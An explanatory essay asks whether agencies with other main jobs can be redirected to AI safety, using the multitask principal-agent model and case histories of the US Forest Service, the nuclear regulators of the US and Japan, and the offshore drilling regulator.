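# Can existing government agencies be redirected to AI safety?

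## How agencies acquire priorities, and why added goals lose out

Since 2023, a number of governments have set out to manage the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Most have given the work to bodies that already had another job, such as ministries that promote economic growth, agencies that protect national security, and laboratories that write industrial standards, and few have created a new regulator. Public administration scholars studied whether a government can redirect such a body to a new purpose long before AI, in agencies that manage forests and license dams.

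"AI safety goals" here means preventing severe misuse of AI systems (such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon), severe accidents, and the loss of human control over the systems. Privacy, copyright and discrimination are also serious matters, but they are different goals and mostly have their own laws. For nearly all the bodies now working on it, safety is an added goal, meaning one that politicians gave to an agency that already had a main job. It has to compete with the agency's embedded priority, the goal that its law, budget, staff, habits and political masters already reward.

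### What each kind of body can compel

A legislature gives a regulator its powers by law. The regulator can typically make binding rules, grant or refuse licences, inspect premises, demand documents and fine those who disobey. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market, and a company that disagrees can go to court but cannot simply sell it anyway.

A standards body cannot force firms to follow its specifications. Its engineers and committees write them, and firms adopt them because they want to make products that work together or that customers trust. A standard becomes binding only when someone with authority requires it, such as a legislature in a statute, a regulator in a rule or a large buyer in a contract.

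Evaluation units are newer. They are government teams that test AI models, especially frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and report on what the models can do and where their safeguards fail. They cannot block a release or fine a developer, and they generally need the developer's consent to access an unreleased model. Examples include Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of the science ministry, and the US centre for testing AI models, which began inside the Commerce Department's standards institute.

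The worry about redirection therefore depends on the kind of agency. A regulator may have all the power it needs but never use it for the added goal, while an evaluation unit may do excellent safety work that changes nothing because a company or another part of government makes the decision.

An agency's mandate is the set of instructions it works under, and how easily they can be undone depends on who issued them. A minister or president can withdraw a letter of instruction about as easily as send one, but repealing a statute takes a majority in the legislature.

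### Where an agency's priorities come from

Almost every agency has more than one goal. The legal scholar Eric Biber, in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), gives the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress told both to develop air transport and to keep it safe. A duty to both promote and regulate an industry is called a dual mandate. Every US federal agency also has general duties, such as weighing environmental harm, cutting paperwork, answering requests for documents and limiting the burden on small firms. The political scientist James Q. Wilson called these secondary duties "contextual goals" in *Bureaucracy* (1989).

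Wilson's book, as Biber reports it, has ample anecdotal evidence that federal agencies narrow the list of goals Congress gives them. For a long time the FBI concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings and neglected drug distribution and other organised crime. Agents could investigate and prosecute a bank robbery with some hope of success, while drug work brought a risk of scandal and corruption. Wilson did not see this narrowing as simply a fault. An agency may need a focused mission to keep up morale and do anything well, which is a reason for caution about reforms that add many goals.

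Biber's longest case, the US Forest Service, shows how many separate factors can sustain one priority. The 1897 act behind the national forests named timber and the protection of water as their purposes. Gifford Pinchot, the Service's founder, then wrote his own view into its instructions, in a letter he drafted and the Secretary of Agriculture signed in 1905. The letter declared that the forests were there for use, and the Service still printed it among its governing policies in the early 1990s.

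The Service also had a financial incentive to favor logging, because a significant part of its budget came from timber sales. Members of the congressional subcommittees that funded it came disproportionately from timber-producing states and districts, and they could write logging targets into committee reports, which the full Congress could not amend. Presidents and their appointees also pressed for logging, the Reagan administration especially hard.

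Inside the Service, careers followed the same measure. Supervisors judged field staff by whether they could "get the cut out", that is, meet the timber quota. In the 1950s over 90 per cent of the professional staff were foresters, whose training treated a steady yield of timber as the heart of the job. Between 10 and 15 per cent of recruits left during their probation, and the Service promoted from within, so that the people at the top had spent decades absorbing its outlook. Surveys in the 1980s found that field officers' attitudes to the trade-off between timber and the environment were much closer to those of the timber industry, the Service's main client, than to those of environmental groups. (An earlier study, of a much smaller sample of rangers, had found the Service balancing the two sides fairly well.)

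Congress gave the Forest Service new goals in 1960, when it added wildlife, recreation and grazing to the agency's statutory purposes, and again in 1976, when it required the Service to maintain the diversity of plants and animals. Shortly after the 1960 act, the chief of the Service assured timber executives that high timber production remained a primary goal. Logging in the national forests reached historic highs in the 1980s. In 1991 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Service spent little on wildlife and regularly failed to do the monitoring it had promised in its own plans. Some of the Service's planning software required a minimum amount of timber regardless of the effect on everything else.

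The Service's handling of information is the detail most relevant to AI. In the 1970s, biologists in the Pacific Northwest warned that logging old forests threatened the spotted owl, and the Service was slow to find out whether they were right. Biber quotes a historian of the dispute who saw in the Service's officials a "fundamental desire not to know more", since knowledge could only get in the way of the timber programme. Officials then cited a lack of adequate data as a reason not to change course.

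### The multitask model

The economics behind this pattern comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), a paper about pay in firms. It opens with a dispute over whether to pay schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills and neglect whatever the tests missed, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Standard theory at the time could not capture the opponents' concern because it gave each worker only one task. When people have several tasks, rewards determine how they divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

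In the model, a principal assigns work to an agent, who chooses how much effort to put into each task. Effort has a personal cost to the agent, C, which rises with the total. The principal cannot see effort directly and has only a noisy measure of results, so the principal pays the agent a fixed sum plus a rate, α, for each unit of measured result. The agent adds effort to each task until the reward for a little more would just cover its cost.

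Now let task 1 have a measure with some error, and task 2 no measure at all. The best rate for the principal to pay on task 1 is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the value to the principal of a little more effort on each task, r is the agent's dislike of risk, and σ² is the size of the error in measuring task 1. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task gets harder as the agent does more of it. The important symbol is C₁₂, which describes how much doing more of one task makes the other harder. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the term with B₂ is subtracted from the numerator, so the principal should pay less for the measurable task when the unmeasurable one is more valuable. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the principal should pay more for the measurable task, because rewarding it also brings about some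 of the other.

When effort on the two tasks is fully interchangeable, any positive reward for the measured task draws all effort away from the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with a building contractor. Few homeowners offer a bonus for finishing on time, though it would be easy to write one into the contract. If a job done without care is worth nothing, and nobody can measure care, the homeowner does best to pay a flat fee, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The argument also assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide that work as they are asked.

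Evidence from business fits the model reasonably well. American electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than independent agents, where they found it hard to measure what each person sold. In fast food, franchise holders keep at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus on sales or profits. But others had recorded these patterns before the model was used to explain them, and none of them concerns a government.

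### An illustration with invented numbers

A made-up ministry illustrates the arithmetic. It has 100 officials and two jobs, promoting the technology industry and preventing AI disasters. The figures below are invented and don't come from Holmstrom and Milgrom. "Credit" means whatever the officials and their director value, such as promotion, a bigger budget or the minister's thanks.

A staff-day of growth work reliably earns 3 units of credit, because it ends in an investment that the minister can announce. A staff-day of safety work earns 5, but only when somebody notices that it succeeded, which happens one time in five, so it earns 1 on average. Every official therefore does better by working on growth, and safety gets no staff-days, even though the ministry officially values a safety success more than a growth success. For safety to compete, somebody would have to notice its successes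 at least 60 per cent of the time, since 60 per cent of 5 is 3. A cautious official would want a higher rate than that, because they would prefer a certain 3 units to an uncertain reward that averages 3.

Suppose the minister gives less credit for growth. Cutting the credit from 3 to 2 changes nothing, since safety still earns only 1. Nobody switches to safety until growth earns less than 1, and few ministers would cut the credit that far for a policy they campaigned on.

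Or the minister could make safety work more visible, by having the officials publish test results or by asking an auditor to count the dangerous flaws they find. Raising the rate of notice from 20 to 40 per cent is not enough by itself. Together with a cut in growth credit to 2 it brings the two jobs level, so half-measures that fail singly can work in combination. At 80 per cent safety earns 4 and every official abandons growth, which no minister wants either. (Real work gives diminishing returns, so real ministries would shift by degrees.)

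The minister's other option is to ring-fence staff by assigning 20 officials to safety and forbidding them to do growth work. These officials do the safety work because it earns them a credit of 1 and they can no longer earn credit from growth. But the ministry's total falls from 300 units of credit a day to 260, and the director gains 2 units for every official who returns to growth work. The arrangement lasts for as long as someone with authority over the director enforces it.

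Formal theory supports this last option. Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled a principal who divides many small tasks between two identical workers, and found it best to give the hardest-to-measure tasks to one and the easiest to the other. The principal can then reward the second worker strongly without drawing effort away from the hard-to-measure tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that a principal who cannot reward a task well should restrict the worker's other activities more tightly, and suggested that this helps explain the rigid rules of bureaucracies. Dividing the work this way assumes that the tasks can be separated, which is impossible when, for example, they are the speed and quality of the same piece of work.

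Prevention does badly under this scheme because its successes are events that do not happen. Blame for a visible disaster might correct for that, but when the disaster is rare, the blame comes late, quite possibly after the officials who could have prevented it have moved to other posts.

### From employees to agencies

Civil servants already draw fixed salaries, so the model, read literally, implies that they should do whatever mix of work they are asked to do. Biber concedes that rewards are much cruder in government than in business, but argues that they still exist. Congress can call agency heads to unpleasant hearings, cut or raise budgets, and widen or narrow an agency's remit, while a president can remove appointees and block initiatives. All of this takes time, which politicians delegated the work to save, so they are likely to reward what they can check quickly.

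Biber therefore predicts that an agency with several goals will do too much on those that are easy to measure, and too little on those that are hard to measure and interfere with the others. This can happen even when the regulated industry has not captured the agency and the staff sincerely share the legislature's aims, provided that the legislature cannot be sure they do and so relies on measured results.

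An agency might stop neglecting a goal if it learned to measure it, but sometimes it can't. Biber gives three examples: rare animals that hide; "wilderness quality", which depends on who is looking (estimates of how much land in Utah had it ran from 3.4 million to over 9 million acres); and the population of a single bird species in a single forest, which could have cost more than a million dollars a year to count in the 1980s. Measuring how much a test had lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe would seem to run into all three problems.

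Even where better measurement is possible, staff may not pursue it. Governments pay less than private firms, so agencies attract people by offering them a mission, and those people have little wish to collect evidence against it. Professional training narrows their view further. This commitment and training would help an AI evaluation unit staffed by safety researchers, at least internally, but would not help the same researchers on loan to a trade ministry.

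Biber raises a serious objection to this whole line of argument himself, which is that the legislature may be getting what it wants. Congress wrote wildlife into the law but kept paying for timber, so the Forest Service may have correctly understood what Congress wanted. He replies that Congress has often been dissatisfied enough to intervene, and that the attitudes and training of the Service's own staff slowed it down independently of any pressure from above. He does not claim to separate the two causes, and says the outcome was probably overdetermined. The same doubt applies to AI. When a ministry neglects safety, the cause may be the agency's bad design, or a government that announced a goal it did not much care about. Redesigning the agency helps only if its design is the problem.

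An agency's old job and its new one do not always conflict. Testing AI models is close to what a standards laboratory already does, and the two jobs may share equipment and skills. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how governments organise regulation, finds both costs and gains in combining missions. Staff who serve several purposes can lose sight of which comes first and put in less effort, but they can also share information and avoid duplicated work. Christopher Carrigan's own research on agencies with competing mandates has made him less inclined than most to blame problems on the combination itself.

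### Remedies, and what they cost

The most direct remedy is for the legislature to take the decision back from the agency. After the Forest Service began reopening protected land as timber prices rose, Congress in 1964 reserved the power to create or abolish wilderness areas. Every change since has needed an act of Congress, and Congress has passed dozens. No legislature could do this for decisions as frequent as whether a particular AI model is fit for release.

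Economists most often recommend splitting the agency. Congress tried this with nuclear power in 1974 and with immigration in 2002, when it divided one service into separate bodies for benefits, enforcement and border control. A new agency can build its mission around the neglected goal. But many goals concern the same thing. If one agency managed logging and another managed recreation on the same hillside, they would need a third to settle their disputes, and it would have the original problem of balancing both goals.

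A government can also try to change an agency from within. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. Biber thinks the law's most important effect may have come from the biologists and other specialists whom agencies hired to write the studies, rather than from the studies themselves. Some of these specialists were isolated within their agency and had no influence on its plans. Others did change their agency's outlook, mainly where courts or public pressure gave managers a reason to listen. Biber calls the overall evidence ambiguous.

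The remaining remedies bring in a second agency, which in the mildest version only comments on the first agency's decisions. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydroelectric dams, had long favoured quick approval, and in 1986 Congress required it to take the views of wildlife agencies more seriously. The legal scholars J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman found that the commission then attached more environmental conditions to its licences, and that this was associated with greater participation by the wildlife agencies. Their analysis did not separate out the effect of lawsuits. But a commenting agency can be ignored, and officials who expect that may stop challenging their colleagues. An evaluation unit that reports to a growth ministry faces much the same problem.

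In the stronger version, the second agency can reject the first agency's proposals. Since the Reagan administration, the White House budget office has reviewed draft regulations to see whether their benefits justify their costs. In August 1983 its officials could not name any rule that an agency had issued over their disapproval, and three years later they could name six. The office's power depended on the president's backing and its own control of agency budgets, and it covered only a fraction of what agencies did.

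The Endangered Species Act also lets outsiders enforce it. The Fish and Wildlife Service judges whether another agency's plans would put a species at risk, and private citizens can sue either agency for failing to meet its duties. Lawsuits over the spotted owl led the Forest Service to cut logging sharply from the late 1980s and brought more money for wildlife. Several studies link the change to the courts, though litigation was not the only cause, since the Service had also hired a more varied staff by then. Biber rates outside enforcement the most effective of the remedies but also among the most expensive. At the Port of Oakland in California, years of reviews and lawsuits involving several agencies with vetoes failed to settle how to dredge the harbour.

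### Five levers and three tests

This material suggests five levers for redirecting an agency: its legal mandate, its money and staff, the choice of its leaders, its place in government, and outside enforcement. Each addresses a different part of the multitask problem.

A legal mandate changes what an agency is supposed to do, but on its own it can achieve little, as the Forest Service showed between 1960 and the late 1980s. Money and staff affect what the agency actually does, as do ring-fencing and the source of the money. Carrigan and Poole report that many scholars think self-funding, through fees from the regulated industry, protects an agency from politicians better than rules against dismissing its head. Some of those scholars fear that it brings the agency closer to the industry, though there is little evidence either way.

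Who leads an agency determines which successes earn credit. Theory and some of the evidence suggest that political appointees bring an agency closer to what its political superiors want, while agencies under career officials tend to perform better overall. An appointee can quickly make safety a higher priority, but the next appointee can drop it. An agency's place in government determines whose approval its leaders need, and therefore which goal competes with safety when money is short. Outside enforcement requires a court, legislature, auditor or other agency that can hold an agency accountable for neglecting a goal.

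None of the levers works automatically. Wilson held that how agencies organise their work explains more of the difference between good and bad ones than money, clients or legal arrangements do, and Carrigan and Poole reach a similar conclusion about regulators. How close divisions are to one another, how well their procedures connect and how varied the staff's training is can reinforce a formal structure or undo it.

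To judge whether an agency has been redirected, it helps to ask whether it does the safety work at all, and whether that work changes decisions when it conflicts with the older priority. The Forest Service failed the first test for years, leaving undone much of the wildlife monitoring it had planned. A ring-fenced team can do everything asked of it and still fail the second test if the people who make decisions never have to act on its findings. Agreement in easy cases is very weak evidence, so the test has to rely on occasions when the agency gave up something it wanted for the sake of safety.

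An agency's work can outlast its political sponsor, as White House review of regulations did. Reagan began the review in its modern form as part of a campaign against regulation. Clinton, from the other party, kept it but narrowed it, so that about a quarter as many rules were under review in 2000 as in 1992. George W. Bush then kept Clinton's version with only minor changes.

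## Nuclear regulators separated from the promotion of nuclear power

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 and split it in 1974. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made a commercial nuclear industry possible and required the AEC both to encourage the use of nuclear power and to regulate its safety. According to the *History* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, AEC officials tried to protect the public without imposing requirements so heavy that they would hold back the new industry.

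During the 1960s a growing number of critics attacked the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor design and the siting of plants. In 1964 the AEC began to update a 1957 estimate of the harm a severe reactor accident could do. The new figures were worse because reactors had grown much larger, and the AEC did not release them until 1973. This delay resembles the Forest Service's slowness over the spotted owl. By 1973 environmental groups had also begun to win court cases against the AEC.

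The AEC spent far more on developing civilian reactors than on regulating them, according to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974). Regulation received $9 million of a combined $239 million in 1969, or less than 4 per cent, and $54 million of $386 million in 1974, or 14 per cent. The regulatory division employed 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 staff, though many of the others worked on nuclear weapons rather than power. The AEC's five commissioners worked mainly on development and left daily regulation to a director below them.

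The committee also found neglect inside the regulatory division. An internal AEC study had judged the precautions against theft of bomb-grade material from private firms "entirely inadequate", partly because this work got lower priority than reactor safety. Removing the AEC's promotional role would not have fixed this, because preventing theft and making reactors safe were both safety goals that competed for the same officials.

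### What the new commission inherited

Worry about safety was only one reason for the split. During the energy shortage of 1973, President Nixon wanted a single agency to develop new sources of energy, and asked Congress for it in a televised address that November. His bill would have moved the AEC's laboratories and reactor programmes into this new agency and left the regulators under a new name, with their internal organisation unchanged. The regulators would have had to rely on the development agency's staff or on outside contractors for safety research.

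The Senate committee thought this too weak. It gave the regulators their own research office, made every commissioner subject to Senate confirmation, and required firms and their employees to report defects promptly. It also put reactor safety, protection against theft and sabotage, and research under separate directors of equal rank. President Ford signed the final act on 11 October 1974, and the two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975, as Wellock and Boyle (2025) recount in *Atomic Fission*, an official history. The development agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

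Nearly all the NRC's staff came from the old regulatory division, which the committee had called "weak and undernourished". The committee worried that former AEC staff would bias the development agency toward nuclear power and against solar or geothermal energy, and it wrote rules to prevent this. It relied mostly on growth to strengthen the regulators. Their operating budget was to rise from $54 million to $125 million, although part of the increase was for safety research that the AEC's development side had managed.

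The NRC also inherited an expectation that it would license many plants. The AEC had forecast that the number of operating reactors in the country would grow from 43 to 1,000 by 2000, and the committee hoped that showing regulators new designs early would speed up licensing. Licences are easy to count, so even an agency whose only formal job was regulation faced the pressure that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe.

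### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College.

The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given primary consideration to overall safety. One of the NRC's own commissioners told the inquiry it was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". Safety problems that affected a number of plants were easier to postpone, because the NRC labelled them "generic" and officials could then license an individual plant without solving them.

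The inquiry also found that warnings had been mishandled. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators made a similar mistake, but because the reactor was at low power, it did no serious harm. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had made sure that operators at other plants learned from it. The utility's operator training at Three Mile Island met the NRC's standards, but Kemeny's commission thought those standards shallow, as *Time* reported in *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*. The NRC proposed to fine the utility $155,000 for safety violations, the most the law then allowed.

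This is strong evidence that four years of separation had not changed the regulators' habits much, although people investigating an accident tend to look for failures. At least one earlier decision went against the industry's interests. Two weeks before the accident, the NRC had ordered five reactors to shut down because engineers had used a faulty method to calculate whether their pipes would survive an earthquake. The order was expensive for the owners, and a regulator that cared only about its industry would have looked for a way to avoid it.

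After the accident, the NRC issued no new operating licences for almost a year. It required better training and control rooms, tightened emergency planning and made sure each plant had an on-site inspector. Congress raised the maximum fine in 1980. The utilities set up their own institute to inspect one another, because an accident at one plant had damaged them all. Kemeny's commission had also wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners, but Carter kept the five and gave their chairman more authority.

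These changes were much larger than any the NRC had made in its first four years. The accident therefore seems to have mattered more than the 1974 division, although a regulator still inside the AEC might have found it harder to hold up licences for so long.

The agency also did not always put safety ahead of cost afterwards. In late 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse and drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year, but then let it run until February 2002. After the shutdown, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large part to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. Safety clearly conflicted with the industry's finances, and the NRC gave way even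 though it was formally independent and had no ministry above it promoting nuclear power.

### Japan's regulator inside the promoting ministry

Japan's regulator from 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was instead part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between regulation and promotion during their careers. A second body under the prime minister, the Nuclear Safety Commission, could give advice but did not license or inspect plants.

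On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Japan's parliament, the National Diet, set up an independent commission under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which reported in July 2012. It called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

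The commission supported this finding with specific examples. NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all electricity there, but NISA had not made the company act. TEPCO had also put off finishing its reassessment of the plant's earthquake resistance until 2016, with NISA's knowledge. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC required American plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of a site. NISA learned of these measures but did not pass them on to Japanese operators. The commission also found that the companies knew more about their plants than NISA did, which let them negotiate over the rules they would have to follow.

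NISA's place in government may not explain all of this. In *Structured to Fail*, Carrigan points out that the Japanese debate closely followed the American one of the early 1970s, and warns that when a government reorganises after a disaster, this shows only that it believed the old structure was at fault. The Diet's commission similarly warned that new people and new names would not solve the problem unless the relationship between regulators and companies changed. The NRC's first years support that warning, because the Americans had already moved their regulators out of the agency that promoted nuclear power when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

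The government announced in August 2011 that it would merge NISA with the advisory commission and put the new agency in the environment ministry. The Diet gave the agency more independence than the government had proposed. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012, is attached to the environment ministry for administration, but its five commissioners make their own decisions, and the prime minister needs the Diet's consent to appoint them.

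Most of the authority's first staff came from NISA, so the Diet also used the founding law to bar staff from transferring to ministries that promote nuclear power. Officials who expect to return to the industry ministry have a reason not to annoy the people who will decide on promotions there, and the rule removes that reason. The law allowed exceptions for the first five years, when the authority most needed experienced people.

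The new authority has enforced safety. It issued stricter standards in 2013 and made existing reactors meet them before they could run again. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident and none running between September 2013 and August 2015. By the end of 2024, fourteen had restarted. In November 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. This was its first refusal under the new standards. It had also barred TEPCO from operating the large Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant from 2021 to 2023 because of security lapses.

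The refusals and bans are better evidence than the small number of restarts, because courts stopped some reactors, local governments withheld agreement to others, and companies scrapped many old units rather than pay for improvements. At Tsuruga and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the authority itself blocked companies that wanted to generate power, when the government also wanted more nuclear power.

The authority has since lost some of its power over how long reactors may run. After Fukushima, Japan limited reactors to 40 years, with one extension of up to 20, and put the limit in the law that the authority enforces. In 2023 the Diet moved the limit into the electricity law and gave the industry minister the power to approve extensions. It also allowed some of the years a reactor had spent shut down to be excluded from the count. The authority still decides whether an old reactor is safe. Four of its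 five commissioners accepted the corresponding safety rules, arguing that how long reactors run was a matter of energy policy. The fifth, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, voted against them, saying that no new scientific finding had prompted the change.

### Congress asks the NRC to be quicker

In the United States, the separation remained a point of pride for decades. The NRC (2014) wrote on its blog that its independence from the Department of Energy was "no small matter". By then, a different complaint was growing. A regulator that gets no credit for new power plants and all the blame for accidents may ask for more analysis than the risk deserves. Supporters of nuclear power argued that the NRC had become such a regulator, and that the public got dirtier or more expensive electricity as a result.

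Congress responded with the ADVANCE Act, which the Senate passed 88 to 2 and President Biden signed in July 2024. It required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would be efficient and would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. The NRC's old mission was to license and regulate nuclear materials to protect health, safety and the environment. The new statement, which the NRC adopted in January 2025, kept the protection of health and safety and added that the agency would do this by "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology.

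This did not restore the AEC's dual mandate, because Congress told the NRC how to regulate and did not make it responsible for the industry's growth. Some promotional language had also always remained in the law. The Atomic Energy Act, which still governs the NRC, declares that atomic energy should serve the general welfare and raise the standard of living, as the NRC notes in *Governing Legislation*. But staff learn from a mission statement which successes will earn them credit, and these now included deployment.

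### The 2025 order

President Trump went considerably further in an executive order of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. He quoted the ADVANCE Act and based a broader instruction on it, that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". He also told the agency to consider nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security when it licenses reactors.

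Trump based his case on how many reactors had been authorised and built. Between 1954 and 1978 the government authorised 133 reactors that were later completed. Since 1978 the NRC had authorised only a fraction of that number, and two of those had entered commercial operation. These figures cannot show how much of the fall the NRC caused, because utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s as construction costs and interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly. Utilities also cancelled many existing orders.

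The order uses almost every means of redirecting an agency. Trump directed the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on any application to keep an old one running. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and to enforce these deadlines he ordered fixed caps on the hourly fees it could recover. He used fees to put pressure on the regulator, though they may also shield a regulator from politicians.

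Meeting a deadline is also easier to measure than reviewing safety thoroughly. Anyone can see whether a decision took 18 months, but few outsiders can tell whether the reviewers asked for one test too few. The order allows the regulator to pause the deadline only when the applicant is at fault, so reviewers who find a hard problem late must settle it quickly, refuse the licence or miss the deadline. The text in the Federal Register commits the government to maintaining the country's reputation for nuclear safety, but it attaches no deadline or money to that commitment.

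Trump also ordered staff cuts, though he allowed some offices to grow, including the one for new reactors. He told the NRC to reduce its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, to the minimum the law requires, and to reconsider the assumption behind its radiation limits that every dose carries risk in proportion to its size. He called that model unscientific, although many radiation protection bodies still use it as a cautious working rule.

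A president cannot change the statute by order, and this order applies only as far as the law permits. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection of the public requires, though it may consider cost for measures beyond that level. Economic benefits might therefore affect how fast the NRC works and some of its requirements above the minimum, but they could not lawfully lower the minimum itself. Much depends on the commissioners, who define "adequate".

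In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under Biden. Hanson said the president had removed him without cause. The law allows a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The White House cited none of these grounds and said that organisations work better when their leaders row in the same direction. The four remaining commissioners could reasonably conclude that their own jobs depended on the president's approval, despite their statutory terms.

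### The rules and staff cuts of 2026

Trump signed a second order, *Executive Order 14301*, on the same day. According to the State of Oklahoma's summary, it moved oversight of test reactors, which companies build to prove a design rather than to sell power, from the NRC to the Department of Energy. The department descends from the part of the AEC that promoted nuclear power.

The NRC can now use the results of that work in its own reviews. Under a rule it completed on 22 October 2026, a company applying for a commercial reactor licence may rely on analyses and test data from reactors that the energy or defence departments have already authorised. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports objections from the Union of Concerned Scientists and two state energy agencies, among others. Opponents feared that some of the data would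 be classified, and that the departments do not accept the same levels of risk as a civilian regulator. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, and stated in the rule that its safety standards had not changed.

Reusing good test data is sensible, since needlessly repeating an experiment adds no safety. But the original order also directs the NRC not to revisit risks that the other departments have already addressed, and to concentrate on those from the new commercial use. If reviewers follow that closely, the judgment of a department that promotes nuclear power could replace theirs on part of the design. The October rule does not formally go this far, since applicants must still meet all the NRC's requirements.

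A second rule changed the hearings in which members of the public can challenge a licence. The NRC now aims to finish them within 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on how complicated the application is. Hearings used to wait for the staff's technical review, but they will now begin soon after the NRC admits a dispute, as The Vanguard USA reported in *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). Challengers may therefore have to argue before the staff finish their analysis. The NRC also no longer requires its staff to assemble a file of documents for each hearing, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). By contrast, the Senate committee gave citizens' groups more access to safety studies in 1974.

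After the public commented, the NRC dropped a plan to limit who could appear without a lawyer and another to make challengers argue their full case before learning whether they would get a hearing. It did not change the test for admitting a challenge.

Both rules are much smaller than the one the NRC proposed on 1 July 2026, a 553-page rewrite of how it licenses and oversees reactors from siting to decommissioning. In February, it had announced a reorganisation to combine its licensing and inspection teams and follow the president's directives on faster deployment, according to POWER Magazine's coverage of *Executive Order 14300*. Combining the teams could help inspectors and reviewers share what they know, but it could also put inspectors under managers who are judged on meeting licensing deadlines.

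Staff were leaving at an unusual rate, and the White House proposed to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts in the 2027 budget. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them. Losing these staff may matter more than any of the rules, because a later president can withdraw an order in a day, but it takes many years to train a reviewer who can tell when an applicant's calculation is wrong.

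The formal separation made in 1974 has lasted. It survived attempts to dismantle the NRC in the early 1980s, which Wellock and Boyle describe, and no president has put the regulator back under the Department of Energy. The priority given to safety has been less secure, because Congress and the president could change the agency's mission, deadlines, income and leaders while leaving it formally separate. The NRC can still refuse a licence, and a refusal under the new deadlines would be good evidence that it remains independent. A loss of independence would be much harder to detect, because the evidence would be mostly questions that reviewers had no time to ask.

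## The offshore drilling regulator, divided after Deepwater Horizon

Until 2010 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and inspected their rigs. Like the AEC, it regulated an industry that it also helped to expand. Interior Secretary James Watt created MMS in 1982 by his own order, without an act of Congress. Until then the US Geological Survey had collected the royalties, amid allegations of fraud. An expert panel had recommended a new agency with royalties as its main job, but Watt also gave it responsibility for leasing and safety, as the Washington Post's *How MMS's partnership with industry led to failure* recounts.

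The MMS was therefore itself a reform. The Survey, a scientific agency, had neglected royalty collection, so Watt moved that work to a body that would take it seriously. Politicians and Congress's auditor welcomed the change, according to a Cato Institute review of Carrigan's book on the subject.

### Three jobs and their rewards

By 2010 the MMS was managing leases on more than 40 million acres of seabed. It collected $13 billion a year, or 95 per cent of the Interior Department's revenue, according to a case study by the Institute for Environmental Diplomacy & Security (2021). Its leases supplied 27 per cent of US domestic oil and 15 per cent of domestic natural gas. About 900 people worked on the offshore programme, which handled leasing, permits and enforcement together. In the Gulf of Mexico the MMS had only about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 production platforms.

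The industry had outgrown its regulator, the MMS. According to statements at a 2010 U.S. House hearing, the number of rigs in the Gulf had risen sharply over two decades and companies had moved into much deeper water, while the MMS stayed small and struggled to recruit engineers and inspectors.

The agency's three jobs were not equally easy to evaluate. Royalties can be measured in dollars, and leasing in acres and sales. Inspections can also be counted, but the count doesn't show whether an inspector understood the equipment or whether a blowout had become less likely. The multitask model would predict that the agency neglected the parts of inspection that are hard to measure.

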